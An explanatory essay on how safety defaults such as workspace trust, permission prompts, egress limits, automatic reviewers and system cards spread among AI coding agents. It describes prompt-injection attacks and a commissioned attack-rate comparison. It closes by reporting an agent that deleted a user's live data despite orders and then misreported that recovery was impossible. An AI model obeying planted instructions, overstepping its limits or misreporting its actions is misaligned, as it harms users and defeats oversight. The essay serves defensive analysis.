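# How safety defaults spread, or fail to spread, across competing AI tools

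## What a safety default is and how to tell whether one has spread

A safety default is a protective setting or practice that applies unless the user of a product, or the company that makes it, acts to remove it. Familiar examples in AI products are a question about whether the user trusts a newly opened project, a request for approval before a command runs, a limit on the internet addresses a program can reach, and a safety document that a company publishes alongside a new model. Some of these are now common among rivals. Others have the same name at several companies but give different amounts of protection, and some have been replaced. Anyone who wants a precaution adopted more widely has reason to ask what made the successful ones spread, but answering that requires a way to tell whether a default has spread.

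Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands, either on a developer's own machine or in the cloud. Default settings matter more for an agent than for an assistant that only suggests text, because an agent can delete a folder or send a file to a stranger, while a suggestion has no effect until a person copies it somewhere. Agents' defaults are also easy to compare, since anyone can install two rival agents and watch what each does before changing any settings.

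### Defaults, options, recommendations and duties

A safety feature is a default only if it applies without the user turning it on, though people easily stretch the word to cover any safety feature a company advertises. OpenAI's Codex, as documented in May 2026, illustrates the difference. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a developer's machine have no network access until the user grants it, which makes the restriction a default. OpenAI also offers a filter that limits traffic to a list of approved addresses, but this is an optional feature because the user has to turn it on. A user who grants network access without the filter gets unrestricted outbound traffic. Users can also run Codex with no approvals and no technical boundary around the agent. OpenAI marks this setting "not recommended", which protects only the users who read the warning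 and follow it.

A user can change a default in a minute and a company can ship a different one in its next release, but only a legislature, regulator or court can release a company from a legal duty, and a breach usually carries a penalty. A practice that companies adopted voluntarily may later become law. After that, we can infer little from their compliance about what they would do without the requirement.

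An employer's policy falls somewhere in between, because an administrator can lock certain settings for every developer in a firm. Some company-wide arrangements can be bypassed. For example, a firm can store a ready-made container (a sealed-off environment for running software) with its code and expect staff to run Claude Code inside it. Anthropic calls this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", because Claude Code also runs without the container.

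### The four conventions

Workspace trust keeps a newly opened project from running code or applying its own settings until the user says the project is trusted. It is called folder trust in command-line tools. Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's project just to read it. Besides source code, the folder may hold instructions to the editor, such as a task to run before the program starts or the location of a program that checks the code for errors. Opening the folder can then be enough to run the stranger's code.

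Microsoft added a trust gate to its editor Visual Studio Code in 2021. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) explains that the team had been adding a separate warning for each weak point as it was discovered, and had come to believe it could not keep up. The editor cannot tell whether code is malicious, but the user often knows where it came from. Until the user marks a folder as trusted, Visual Studio Code keeps it in Restricted Mode, which blocks or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, many extensions and AI agents. Other editors, including Zed and the Theia IDE, have similar gates.

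Agents have given such gates more to block. An MCP server is a helper program that gives an agent extra tools, such as database access, through a shared connection standard called the Model Context Protocol. In Zed, a project's settings file can specify an MCP server to install and start on the developer's machine. Zed gives this as one reason that every project opens restricted.

A permission prompt is a request for the user's approval before an agent takes a particular action. For example, if a developer asks an agent to clear out old test files and the agent proposes a command that deletes a whole directory, it shows the command and waits for the developer to accept or refuse. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes asking every time as "a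 safe default" but notes that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

Many similar permission prompts also lead to approval fatigue, a decline in the user's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who keep clicking "approve" but stop looking closely at what they are approving. Some users avoid the prompts by switching to bypass mode, where the agent acts with no prompts and no reviewer. Others use an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, while OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, both call theirs Auto-review.

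A network egress limit restricts the outside addresses to which an agent can send data. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in an online shop. It reads a file that contains the password to the customer database, and a web page where an attacker has planted a line telling any AI system to send passwords to a certain address. Text planted in material an agent reads, to make it follow someone else's instructions instead of the user's, is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, an egress limit can still stop the password from leaving. Agents are switched off in Restricted Mode because of the same danger. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* points out that an agent could end up reading any file in a project.

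Egress limits are usually part of a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. Permission prompts control whether an action happens, while a sandbox limits its effects if it does. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, which run outside it, and that any setup with outbound access can leak whatever data the agent can read.

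The last of the four, the system card, is a document published with a model or product to report that release's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Many people call it a model card. A school choosing a homework helper might read the card to find out how the developer tested the model's answers to distressed teenagers. A system card is different from a safety framework, which is a company's published policy setting out in advance which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

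### A test of spread in four parts

Whether companies have become alike depends heavily on what one measures. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review about four decades of research on why organisations resemble each other, and find that researchers have never agreed on which kind of similarity counts. In one study they discuss, public bodies in the United Kingdom looked very similar when measured by compliance with outside pressure, but much less so when measured by convergence on a common practice.

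Boxenbaum and Jonsson also describe decoupling, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a practice without necessarily carrying it out. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed the idea in 1977 as a way for organisations to satisfy society's expectations while working as they always had. Decoupling depends on outsiders taking the organisation at its word, so organisations that do it have a motive to avoid inspection. Something similar can happen with software even when a company isn't cynical, because a small team in a hurry can build the dialog box but miss half of what the original blocked.

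A useful test of spread therefore has to look past the name of a feature. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Presence: is the protection in the product at all?
2. First launch: is it on when a new user starts the product, with no settings changed?
3. Strength: does it protect as much as the original?
4. Survival: does it last through later releases?

Strength is the hardest to judge, because you have to name the original default and the danger it guards against. An agent that has no extensions is no less safe for not blocking them. But an agent that asks whether the user trusts a folder only after starting the folder's MCP servers doesn't protect the user from those servers, even though it has copied the question.

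Checking whether a default has survived means asking the other three questions again about a later version, and tracking the protection rather than the dialog. In 2021, Visual Studio Code showed a large dialog asking users whether they trusted each new folder. Today it opens the folder in Restricted Mode with a banner and, by default, no question, so the protection remains. Claude Code is a harder case because automatic review has replaced permission prompts as its usual default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's own testing. If that result holds in ordinary use, the protection has improved even though the prompt is gone. If it doesn't, the default has not survived.

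A tool can include a safety feature without turning it on by default. Suppose the March release notes for Larch, an invented command-line coding agent, announce a feature called folder trust. If a user turns it on, Larch asks whether they trust each new project. Until they say yes, it ignores the project's settings file and starts none of the MCP servers listed there. But the feature is off by default, so when a developer installs Larch and opens a stranger's project, Larch starts the stranger's MCP server without asking, before the developer has typed anything.

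Larch passes the test for presence but fails the one for first launch, because its folder trust setting is off by default. A buyer's comparison table with a column for folder trust would still show a tick for Larch. With the setting on, Larch may block everything that Visual Studio Code blocks, but hardly anyone will have it on. Visual Studio Code's own history offers some evidence for this. Dias recounts that before settling on the large dialog, the team tried opening folders in Restricted Mode with only a quiet notification offering to lift it. People ignored the notification, very few granted trust, and participants in user studies spent their time trying to repair an editor they thought they had broken. Dias gives no figures, and this was one team's testing, but it suggests that many people keep whatever setting the software starts with, which in Larch would leave folders unrestricted.

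Suppose Larch turns the setting on for everyone in June. It now passes on first launch, and it becomes worth checking how strong its gate is. If Larch turns the setting off again in September because customers complained, it fails on survival. A default has spread among rivals to the extent that their products pass all four parts, so a survey that records only presence will overstate how far it has spread.

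### Four explanations, and why likeness does not show copying

There are four main explanations of what makes a safety default spread. The first is that companies copy protections they see working in competitors' products. The second is that companies add a protection after an attack or a published flaw makes the lack of one too damaging to ignore. The third is that rules or large customers require it, and companies comply to stay within the law or win the contract. The fourth is that only protections convenient enough for users to tolerate stay switched on, whatever companies try.

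These overlap with an older theory. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations are so alike and distinguished three routes. Organisations may imitate others when they are uncertain what to do (mimetic), yield to political influence and the need to appear legitimate (coercive), or follow the norms of a profession whose members carry the same ideas from one employer to the next (normative).

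Copying between rivals is the mimetic route. Large customers, like governments, exert coercive pressure, since Boxenbaum and Jonsson count requiring a firm to be certified before it can become a supplier as coercive. None of the four explanations is specifically about professional norms, but these norms probably help incidents lead to new defaults. Security researchers and the engineers who receive their reports tend to agree on what a decent product does, so a report can lead to a change before anyone has been attacked. Zed introduced its restricted mode after vulnerability reports.

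Convenience fits none of the three routes, but DiMaggio and Powell's theory leaves room for it. Powell (2023) summarised the theory in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, and started with competition. Where competition is fierce and organisations are strongly selected for performance, those in the same niche grow alike anyway. The three routes come into play where that condition fails. Coding agents compete hard for the same developers, so some of their similarity may exist only because users abandoned more annoying tools.

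Two products having the same protection is weak evidence that one company copied the other. The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt on Apple's computers and bubblewrap on Linux. One company may have imitated the other, but Seatbelt comes with the operating system and bubblewrap is freely available, so two teams might well have chosen both independently. They could equally have been responding to the same attack or the same customer's purchasing requirements. Showing that one copied the other requires dates in the right order, an engineer's account of where the idea came from, or an arbitrary detail, ideally a mistake, that appears in both products. Even then, the motive is uncertain. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) distinguishes firms that follow a rival because they think it knows something from firms that follow to avoid falling behind. Only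 the first group treats the rival's choice as evidence that the protection works.

System cards may spread differently from the other three conventions. Workspace trust, permission prompts and egress limits are product settings. Outsiders can test them, users can often switch them off, and they can gradually weaken if they irritate users every day. A system card is a company practice that doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and the company that writes it bears the burden of staff time and awkward disclosures. Users' convenience therefore probably matters less to whether the practice spreads, and outside demands more.

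The four-part test also applies to cards, with some adjustments. Presence means the company publishes cards, first launch means the card comes out with the model, and survival means later models get cards too. Strength is harder to test because readers cannot install a card and try it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's evaluations, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. If two cards have the same headings and equally reassuring findings, an outsider may be unable to tell which company evaluated its model properly.

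## The view that rivals copy what works

Developers can install a second coding agent in minutes and try it on the same project, so a company that makes its agent more pleasant to use can win customers from a rival within weeks. Few developers can measure how safe an agent is, but all of them notice how often it interrupts them. A safeguard that also reduces interruptions therefore attracts customers to the first company that ships it, and rivals lose customers until they ship it too.

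Copying such a safeguard also takes little work. Engineers can read a competitor's release notes, run its product and sometimes read its code. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the policy that sets what Codex's automatic reviewer blocks is in a public repository, where any rival can study it. If this view is right, competition can spread a safeguard without a regulator or an attack, even among companies that don't care much about safety.

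Automatic reviewers fit the argument well because they remove so many interruptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have stopped to wait for a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and in four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue. That left three interruptions instead of 720. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), though that may be because the keenest developers turned it on first.

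### How automatic reviewers spread in 2026

Anthropic made the first public release in March 2026, when it offered auto mode as a research preview to Claude Code customers on its Team plan, who had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic presented it as a middle option between manual approval and bypass mode. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews proposed actions and sorts them into safe and risky.

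OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review for Codex on 23 April. Cursor followed on 29 May and went further than either company had, shipping its own Auto-review as the "recommended default", according to the change history in its *Run Modes*. A week earlier it had retired its Ask Every Time mode. New users can no longer select that mode, but they can recreate it by choosing the Allowlist mode and leaving the list of pre-approved actions empty. By 23 June Cursor's documentation described Auto-review simply as the default, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

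Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August. It kept the mode optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, but planned to make it their default within about a month. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again starting with individual and Team plans.

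Two more companies offer automatic reviewers but do not make them the default. The French developer Mistral is gradually introducing a mode called smart-approve in its agent Vibe Code. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes a default mode that allows file edits and asks the user about shell commands. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has an option called Assisted permissions, in which a language model judges each action and refers any it does not approve to the user. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual approval as the default.

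OpenAI has not changed its default either. OpenAI's *Sandbox* still gives "user" as the default reviewer, with the automatic reviewer as the alternative. In the desktop app, users must enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu, and *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, explains that enabling the mode does not select it. On 7 August, the day Anthropic announced its switch, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new command-line flag that sends approval requests to the automatic reviewer. The flag saves users from editing a configuration file, as Vaughan (2026) describes in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, but they still have to choose Auto-review.

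| Product | Automatic reviewer | What a new user starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode, March 2026 | Automatic reviewer since August 2026 on individual and Team plans |
| Codex | Auto-review, April 2026 | Sandbox, with the user approving exceptions |
| Cursor | Auto-review, May 2026 | Automatic reviewer since May 2026 |
| Vibe Code | Smart-approve | Automatic file edits, with the user approving shell commands |
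| Visual Studio Code | Assisted permissions | Manual approval |

All five products therefore have the feature, and two turn it on at first launch. OpenAI does not turn on Auto-review by default, even though Trębacz and colleagues call it "a safer default" and report that it accounts for most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app. The most likely reason is that OpenAI has less to gain, because Codex's sandbox already lets routine commands run without a prompt, whereas Claude Code used to ask about every file edit and shell command.

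### What Visual Studio Code turned on in June

In June 2026 Microsoft appeared to go much further than its rivals. Its release notes for 10 June, *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026), announced that "Autopilot is now enabled by default in VS Code". Autopilot approves all of an agent's actions with no reviewer, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise halt the work. Techzine reported that the release "enables Autopilot by default for all users", which readers could easily have taken to mean that every new session now ran unsupervised.

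Microsoft had made Autopilot available by default as an option. Version 1.111, released on 9 March, added a menu where users chose Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals or a preview of Autopilot for each session (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). A separate setting determines the level at which new chats start. "Enabled" had the same meaning in the March release. According to NTCompatible, Autopilot was enabled by default for people running early test builds, but every action still went through the user's approval settings by default. Microsoft still lists manual approval as the starting level, and users must confirm a warning the first time they select Autopilot.

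The one exception is in a companion window for managing several agents, where a developer can give an agent its own worktree, a second working copy of the project. Sessions in a worktree always run with every action allowed. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's, but it doesn't limit which other files or network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

### What the source code of eleven agents has in common

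Source code is a better place to look for copying than release dates, which can only show who shipped first. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven agents' harnesses. A harness is everything in an agent except the AI model, including its tools, its permission checks and the loop that keeps it working. They examined the same seven components in a July 2026 release of each agent. They had already studied eight of the agents in April, so they could also compare two versions of each, about three months apart. Their evidence on Claude Code is less secure than the rest because it comes from a circulating source snapshot, not from code that Anthropic published.

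They found that convergence turned into imitation over those three months. Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, which are commands the user sets to run automatically at fixed moments, such as just before the agent uses a tool. Two teams might independently decide to add hooks, but they would be unlikely to choose the same set of names by chance. OpenAI also shipped an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, began to read Claude Code's plugin format.

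The likely motive is to win customers. Barbaste and colleagues see the importers as part of a wider effort to make it easier to switch between agents, and shared names serve the same purpose. Lieberman and Asaba would class this as keeping up with a rival, which doesn't show that OpenAI judged Anthropic's design to be safer.

Some protection can still carry over when tools share a vocabulary. A hook that runs before a tool call can refuse the call, so a firm might use one to stop its agents from uploading customer records. If a second agent uses the same names, the firm can move there without rewriting the rule from scratch, but it would still have to test the result. Microsoft warns customers moving hooks between two of its own agent runtimes that copying a hook does not preserve the tool names, arguments or output format it depends on. If the upload tool has a different name in the new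 runtime, the hook may not block the upload.

The eleven agents are much less alike in their sandboxes and approval rules. They range from Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines whose only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps, to Codex, which combines written rules, a reviewer model and operating-system sandboxes on three platforms. Barbaste and colleagues did find that, between April and July, behavioural rules generally moved from the agents' prompts into configuration settings. This should strengthen rules about permissions, because a model can ignore a sentence in its prompt more easily than a setting that the surrounding program enforces.

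They also found that none of the eleven builds on a general-purpose agent framework. If rival agents shared a framework, one update to it could give all of them the same protection. Without a shared framework, each company has to notice the safeguard, decide to adopt it and write its own version, which may be weaker than the original.

### Copying or common pressure

A wider survey from the same year, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), reached a different conclusion about why agents are alike. It covered 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access, such as which folders it may open, fifteen ask for approval while the agent is running, and fourteen let users write policies for it to follow. Wang, Li and Tian found no system that labels data by how far the agent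 should trust it, and none that relies on a model to check each action against the user's intent, although researchers have published on both ideas. They infer that the companies "independently converged" on human control after learning from experience that it is more reliable.

The counts are useful evidence that a system has at least one mechanism of the relevant kind, but they don't measure whether the mechanism is on at first launch. They also come from a single date, so we can't tell from them who adopted what first. Wang and colleagues treat the 21 systems as a natural experiment, which assumes that the teams made their choices independently. But the teams can read one another's documentation and use one another's products. If they do, fifteen companies that ask for approval may represent only a few separate judgments that asking works.

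The survey's count of zero for automated checking was soon out of date. In March and April, as the survey was closing, Anthropic and OpenAI released automated reviewers that consider the user's intent. By the end of August, Claude Code and Cursor, two of the survey's examples of human-centred design, were giving most new users a reviewer by default. These reviewers still work alongside limits that people set, and they can return a decision to the user, so the survey's claim that no company trusts a model alone may still hold. But if long experience had taught the companies a firm lesson about human approval, it is strange that two of them replaced it as the default within months.

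Copying should look different from a response to common pressure. Companies under the same pressure will tend to respond at about the same time, give similar reasons and build something that fits their existing product. A copied safety default should appear some time after the original and may include its arbitrary details.

OpenAI's reviewer looks more like a response to common pressure than copying. In *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, Vaughan (2026) described an experimental Codex feature called Smart Approvals on 26 March, the same month as Anthropic's preview. In *Codex CLI Guardian Approval*, Vaughan (2026) reported that a separate model was deciding on approvals by 20 April, three days before the public launch. If Smart Approvals was an early form of the same reviewer, OpenAI had probably started work before it could learn much from Anthropic. The two companies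 also describe the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do. Anthropic found the same kind of rule in its customers' settings.

The designs differ too. Claude Code's auto mode checks each tool call, while Codex's reviewer checks only requests to go beyond what the sandbox and existing rules allow. Both have a limit of three refusals in a row, after which Claude Code goes back to asking the user and Codex abandons the current turn. The shared limit is weak evidence of copying, because three is a natural choice.

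Cursor is a more plausible case of copying. It released its reviewer five weeks after OpenAI and gave it the same name, "Auto-review". Like Codex, it tries to run shell commands in a sandbox before consulting the reviewer. But the name is a plain description that two teams could have chosen separately. Or better AI models may have made reviewers practical for everyone at once. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intention. Cursor runs its reviewer on a small Google model, with a small Anthropic model as a backup. Once models like these were good enough and cheap enough, a company no longer needed to train its own.

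GitHub, which Microsoft owns, provides a clearer case of a borrowed safety control. In June 2026 it gave administrators a way to stop its Copilot agents from skipping permission prompts. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) tells them to set "disableBypassPermissionsMode" to "disable", which is literally a double negative. Anthropic had already used the same form for auto mode, which administrators turn off by setting "disableAutoMode" to "disable". "Bypass permissions" is also Claude Code's name for running without prompts, whereas the menu in Visual Studio Code called it Bypass Approvals. Pressures common to both companies don't explain such an odd choice of wording, though the code's revision history could show whether GitHub copied it.

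### Competing on a published attack rate

Competition can reward a safeguard more directly if buyers can see how well it works. In July 2026 Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run the same prompt-injection attacks against Claude Code and Codex. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have made the agent do lasting harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

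Anthropic published the results with its announcement of the new default. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With Auto-review on, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Full Access mode, where Codex has neither a reviewer nor a sandbox, 19.03% succeeded.

These figures are weaker evidence about the two reviewers than they appear. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Almost all of the gap between the companies therefore came from the underlying models, and auto mode had hardly any attacks left to stop. Auto-review had more to stop, but some of the improvement over Full Access may have come from the sandbox.

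The test had other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser with its own software, so it did not test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. It had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model that does not appear in the results. That could have made the attacks more effective against newer Claude models, or less effective if Anthropic had since fixed the older model's weaknesses. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the result. Ten runs of one scenario are also not ten independent tests. If we count scenarios instead of runs, no successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% among similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

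Even with these limits, the comparison is a case of competition on safety. Anthropic used a rival's attack rate to promote its own product, and OpenAI now has a public number to improve on. Customers could not have made this comparison from each company's separate evaluations, which use different attacks and define success differently. But Anthropic chose the test and when to publish the results. A company that commissions a comparison and loses has good reason not to publish it, so buyers will mostly see comparisons that favor the company that commissioned them.

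### Rivals copy autonomy too

A sceptic can accept that rivals copy one another but deny that this makes anyone safer. Users like an automatic reviewer because it spares them prompts, and a company can remove the prompts without adding a reviewer. All five products in the table have a mode that runs everything unchecked. The slang for it has spread too, with Codex and Vibe Code both accepting a "--yolo" flag, short for "you only live once", and Visual Studio Code offering a "/yolo" command. Visual Studio Code also had an unsupervised mode before it had one with a reviewer, since the menu that introduced Autopilot in March had no level with a reviewer.

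Companies can also copy a reviewer without the protection around it. In Codex, the reviewer is a second line of defence after the sandbox, and only about 7% of actions reached it in OpenAI's illustrative breakdown. Mistral warns that smart-approve "is a classifier, not a sandbox", and that a call it classifies as safe runs with the same access as the user's own account. If it wrongly classifies a command that deletes files as safe, nothing in smart-approve limits the damage.

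Defenders of competition can reply that a reviewer shouldn't be compared only with careful human approval, because many developers had already switched to bypass mode to avoid the prompts, and a reviewer gives them more protection. That is a fair point about individual users, but it doesn't explain which safeguards spread. Sandboxes also reduce interruptions, as they do in Codex, yet they have spread less evenly. Microsoft still labels Visual Studio Code's agent sandbox a preview, and experimental on Windows. One likely reason is that a sandbox needs separate engineering for each operating system, while a company can build a basic reviewer by sending proposed actions to an existing model with a written policy. Competition seems to favour safeguards that are easy to build and pleasant to use, regardless of how much they protect.

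## The view that incidents and disclosed flaws force the change

Competition doesn't easily explain why several code editors have workspace trust. The feature interrupts people and switches off other features they wanted, and it usually doesn't benefit them because most folders are harmless. A likely reason editors have it is that someone showed the companies what could happen without it.

Before anyone reports a flaw, a product team weighs the visible annoyance of users against a harm that may never occur. A report changes that comparison. The team can no longer plead ignorance if an attacker later uses the flaw. Researchers often set a publication date, after which attackers will know about it too. The report also gives any engineers who already wanted the safeguard a working demonstration to point to. If real harm follows, the chief executive may have to defend the old default in public.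 These pressures apply even if users dislike the safeguard, so incidents could produce protections that competition would not.

### Visual Studio Code acted before an attack

Microsoft shipped Workspace Trust in the May 2021 release of Visual Studio Code in response to disclosed flaws, not an attack. The release notes, Visual Studio Code's *May 2021 (version 1.57)* (2021), link the feature to a numbered entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. In July 2021, Dias wrote that nobody had yet exploited a project this way through the editor, and credited the outside experts who had reported each flaw.

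The number of reports seems to have mattered more than the severity of any one, since each had added to the separate warnings. A user's answer to one warning did not carry over to the rest of the project, and the warning for ESLint, a code-checking extension, blocked the whole window. The reports started the change, but convenience also contributed to it, because a single question about the whole folder was less irritating.

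Visual Studio, Microsoft's older and separate development tool, followed within months. In August 2021, Microsoft (2021) said the next preview version would turn on a similar trust check by default. This time the company cited real attacks on other companies' software as the reason. It named three, including Nobelium, the espionage campaign that spread through SolarWinds software. It also mentioned that Visual Studio Code had recently introduced its own feature, which served as a model.

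### Two editors with a similar gap

Zed and Cursor can be compared more closely than most software products. In late 2025, the security firm Mindgard told both companies, a month apart, that just opening a stranger's project could run the stranger's code.

Mindgard's *Zed IDE Vulnerabilities & Coordinated Disclosure* gives a timeline of the first case. The firm sent Zed the details on 16 November. Zed replied the next day and by 21 November had set a fix date of 10 December. On 8 December it asked for another week because its engineers wanted to address more than the two reported problems. On 17 December, 31 days after receiving the details, Zed released a preview version that opened every new project in Restricted Mode.

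Zed's changes went well beyond Mindgard's reports, which described two ways a project's settings could start programs. Zed stopped applying any project settings until the user trusted the project, and it extended this restriction to projects on remote machines, which Mindgard had not mentioned. Zed wrote that the changes "aren't based on theory" and cited the reports as evidence. Users can turn the restriction off for all projects, but it is on at first launch, and Zed still documents it that way.

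Cursor had less to build because its editor is a modified copy of Visual Studio Code, which already includes Workspace Trust, but Cursor ships with the feature turned off. A user raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023, and a maintainer replied with the name of the setting that turns it on. Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* recounts that exchange and adds the firm's own warning from 2024. Imperva wrote to Cursor but had received no reply when it published.

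The most prominent warning came in September 2025, when Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that Cursor's default setting let a project run code as soon as a developer opened it. Cursor told Oasis that users could enable Workspace Trust themselves and promised updated guidance. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) noted that the company had not mentioned changing the default.

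Cursor's 2025 documentation explained why the feature was disabled by default: "Restricted mode breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for." It recommended using a different tool, such as a basic text editor, for projects that users did not trust. In September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* still described the feature as disabled by default, for the same reason. As with the invented agent Larch, the protection exists but does nothing for new users unless they turn it on.

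Mindgard reported a flaw to Cursor on 15 December 2025, two days before Zed released its gate. The flaw let a project run a hidden program on Windows as soon as a user opened its folder. According to The Hacker News (2026), Cursor took a month to send a substantive reply. Its bug-reporting programme then closed the report as out of scope, reopened it when Mindgard objected, and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard asked for news in February, March and April and heard nothing. It published the full details on 14 July 2026.

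Cursor responded the next day with *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. The company admitted that it should have replied to the researcher sooner, but maintained that the flaw fell outside its bug bounty programme and offered Workspace Trust as the control for customers who open risky projects. An update in August announced a fix for the flaw, but the default did not change.

The two cases do not match perfectly, because Mindgard reported a missing trust gate to Zed but a fault in how the editor starts up to Cursor. Nobody had publicly shown that Workspace Trust would stop the Cursor fault. The gap that Imperva and Oasis described is a closer match to Zed's, and Cursor had had two years' notice of it when Mindgard wrote to Zed.

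### Why Zed moved and Cursor did not

Cursor knew about the gap and had many chances to close it. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* counts nearly two hundred Cursor releases between Mindgard's private report and its reply to Cursor's statement. The reason Cursor left the gap open must lie in what it stood to lose by acting, or in whether it thought the problem was its own.

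Cursor certainly had more to lose from the gate than Zed did. Zed designed a new gate to fit its product, and lists project settings, language servers (helper programs that analyse code) and MCP servers among the things Restricted Mode blocks, but not the AI assistant itself. Cursor inherited a gate that switches off the features people install Cursor to use. Mindgard agrees with Cursor that the gate has this effect but draws the opposite conclusion, that a control is not an adequate answer to a flaw if customers must give up the product's main purpose to use it.

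Other companies have found ways around this problem. IBM's coding tool Bob keeps working in a folder the user has not trusted, but it ignores the project's settings, does not connect to the project's MCP servers, and asks before running any tool, even for users who normally approve tools automatically. Snowflake's CoCo Desktop is stricter. It replaces the chat window with a trust question, and the agent cannot read the folder until the user answers. Users who trust the project can then use the agent, so even blocking all AI features until they answer delays most people only a moment per project. Cursor's stated reason is therefore a good argument against leaving people in Restricted Mode for long, but a weaker one against asking whether they trust a project.

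The companies also disagreed about whose problem it was. Cursor describes a "shared responsibility model", under which customers decide which projects to open and bear the risk if one is malicious. Zed, in announcing its gate, said the first burden of security falls on the company that makes the software. That difference affects which reports a company treats as flaws. In February 2026, while Mindgard was waiting for an answer, Cursor published an advisory and a fix for a different problem, which let code escape from its sandbox. An escape counts as a flaw because the company has told users the sandbox will contain code. A company that ships a gate switched off has made no such promise to new users, so it can treat a complaint about the gate as a disagreement over product design.

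Two companies are too few to show whether cost or attitude mattered more, and responses from other companies vary widely. JetBrains, which makes several popular editors, fixed a flaw reported by the same Mindgard researcher in December 2025, according to Mindgard's *From Project Guidance to Command Execution*. Mindgard knew of no confirmed fix for a flaw in ByteDance's editor Trae when it published *The Growing Risk of AI IDEs as a Breach Vector*. Another security firm, Cymulate, reported problems similar to Cursor's Windows flaw to several companies. The Hacker News found that, as of 4 June 2026, GitHub and Google had accepted the findings but not shipped a fix, while OpenAI and Cursor had closed the reports without treating the problems as vulnerabilities.

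### When someone gets hurt

When a flaw is reported, a company can still argue about how likely an attack is. Actual damage should be harder to dismiss. Both have now occurred with Visual Studio Code's trust prompt. In January 2026, the research team Jamf Threat Labs described attackers who sent developers malicious projects, often disguised as part of a job application. The prompt asked victims whether they trusted the project, and the harmful code ran if they said yes.

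Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports the argument that followed. Daniel Imms, who works on the editor, replied that users had overridden the protection designed for this situation. But he also said the team planned to change the default for tasks that start automatically, and he passed on suggestions about the dialog. He doubted that the editor would ever open every unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, because that would be a big change for users, but Visual Studio Code now does this. Microsoft may have had other reasons, but this sequence is what we would expect if incidents force changes to defaults.

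The best-known case of an AI agent causing the damage by itself happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform that builds and hosts apps. Replit's agent deleted live data belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it by hand. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was only a demonstration, though Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work. Replit had been using one database for previews, tests and the live app, so an agent working on a new feature could reach real records.

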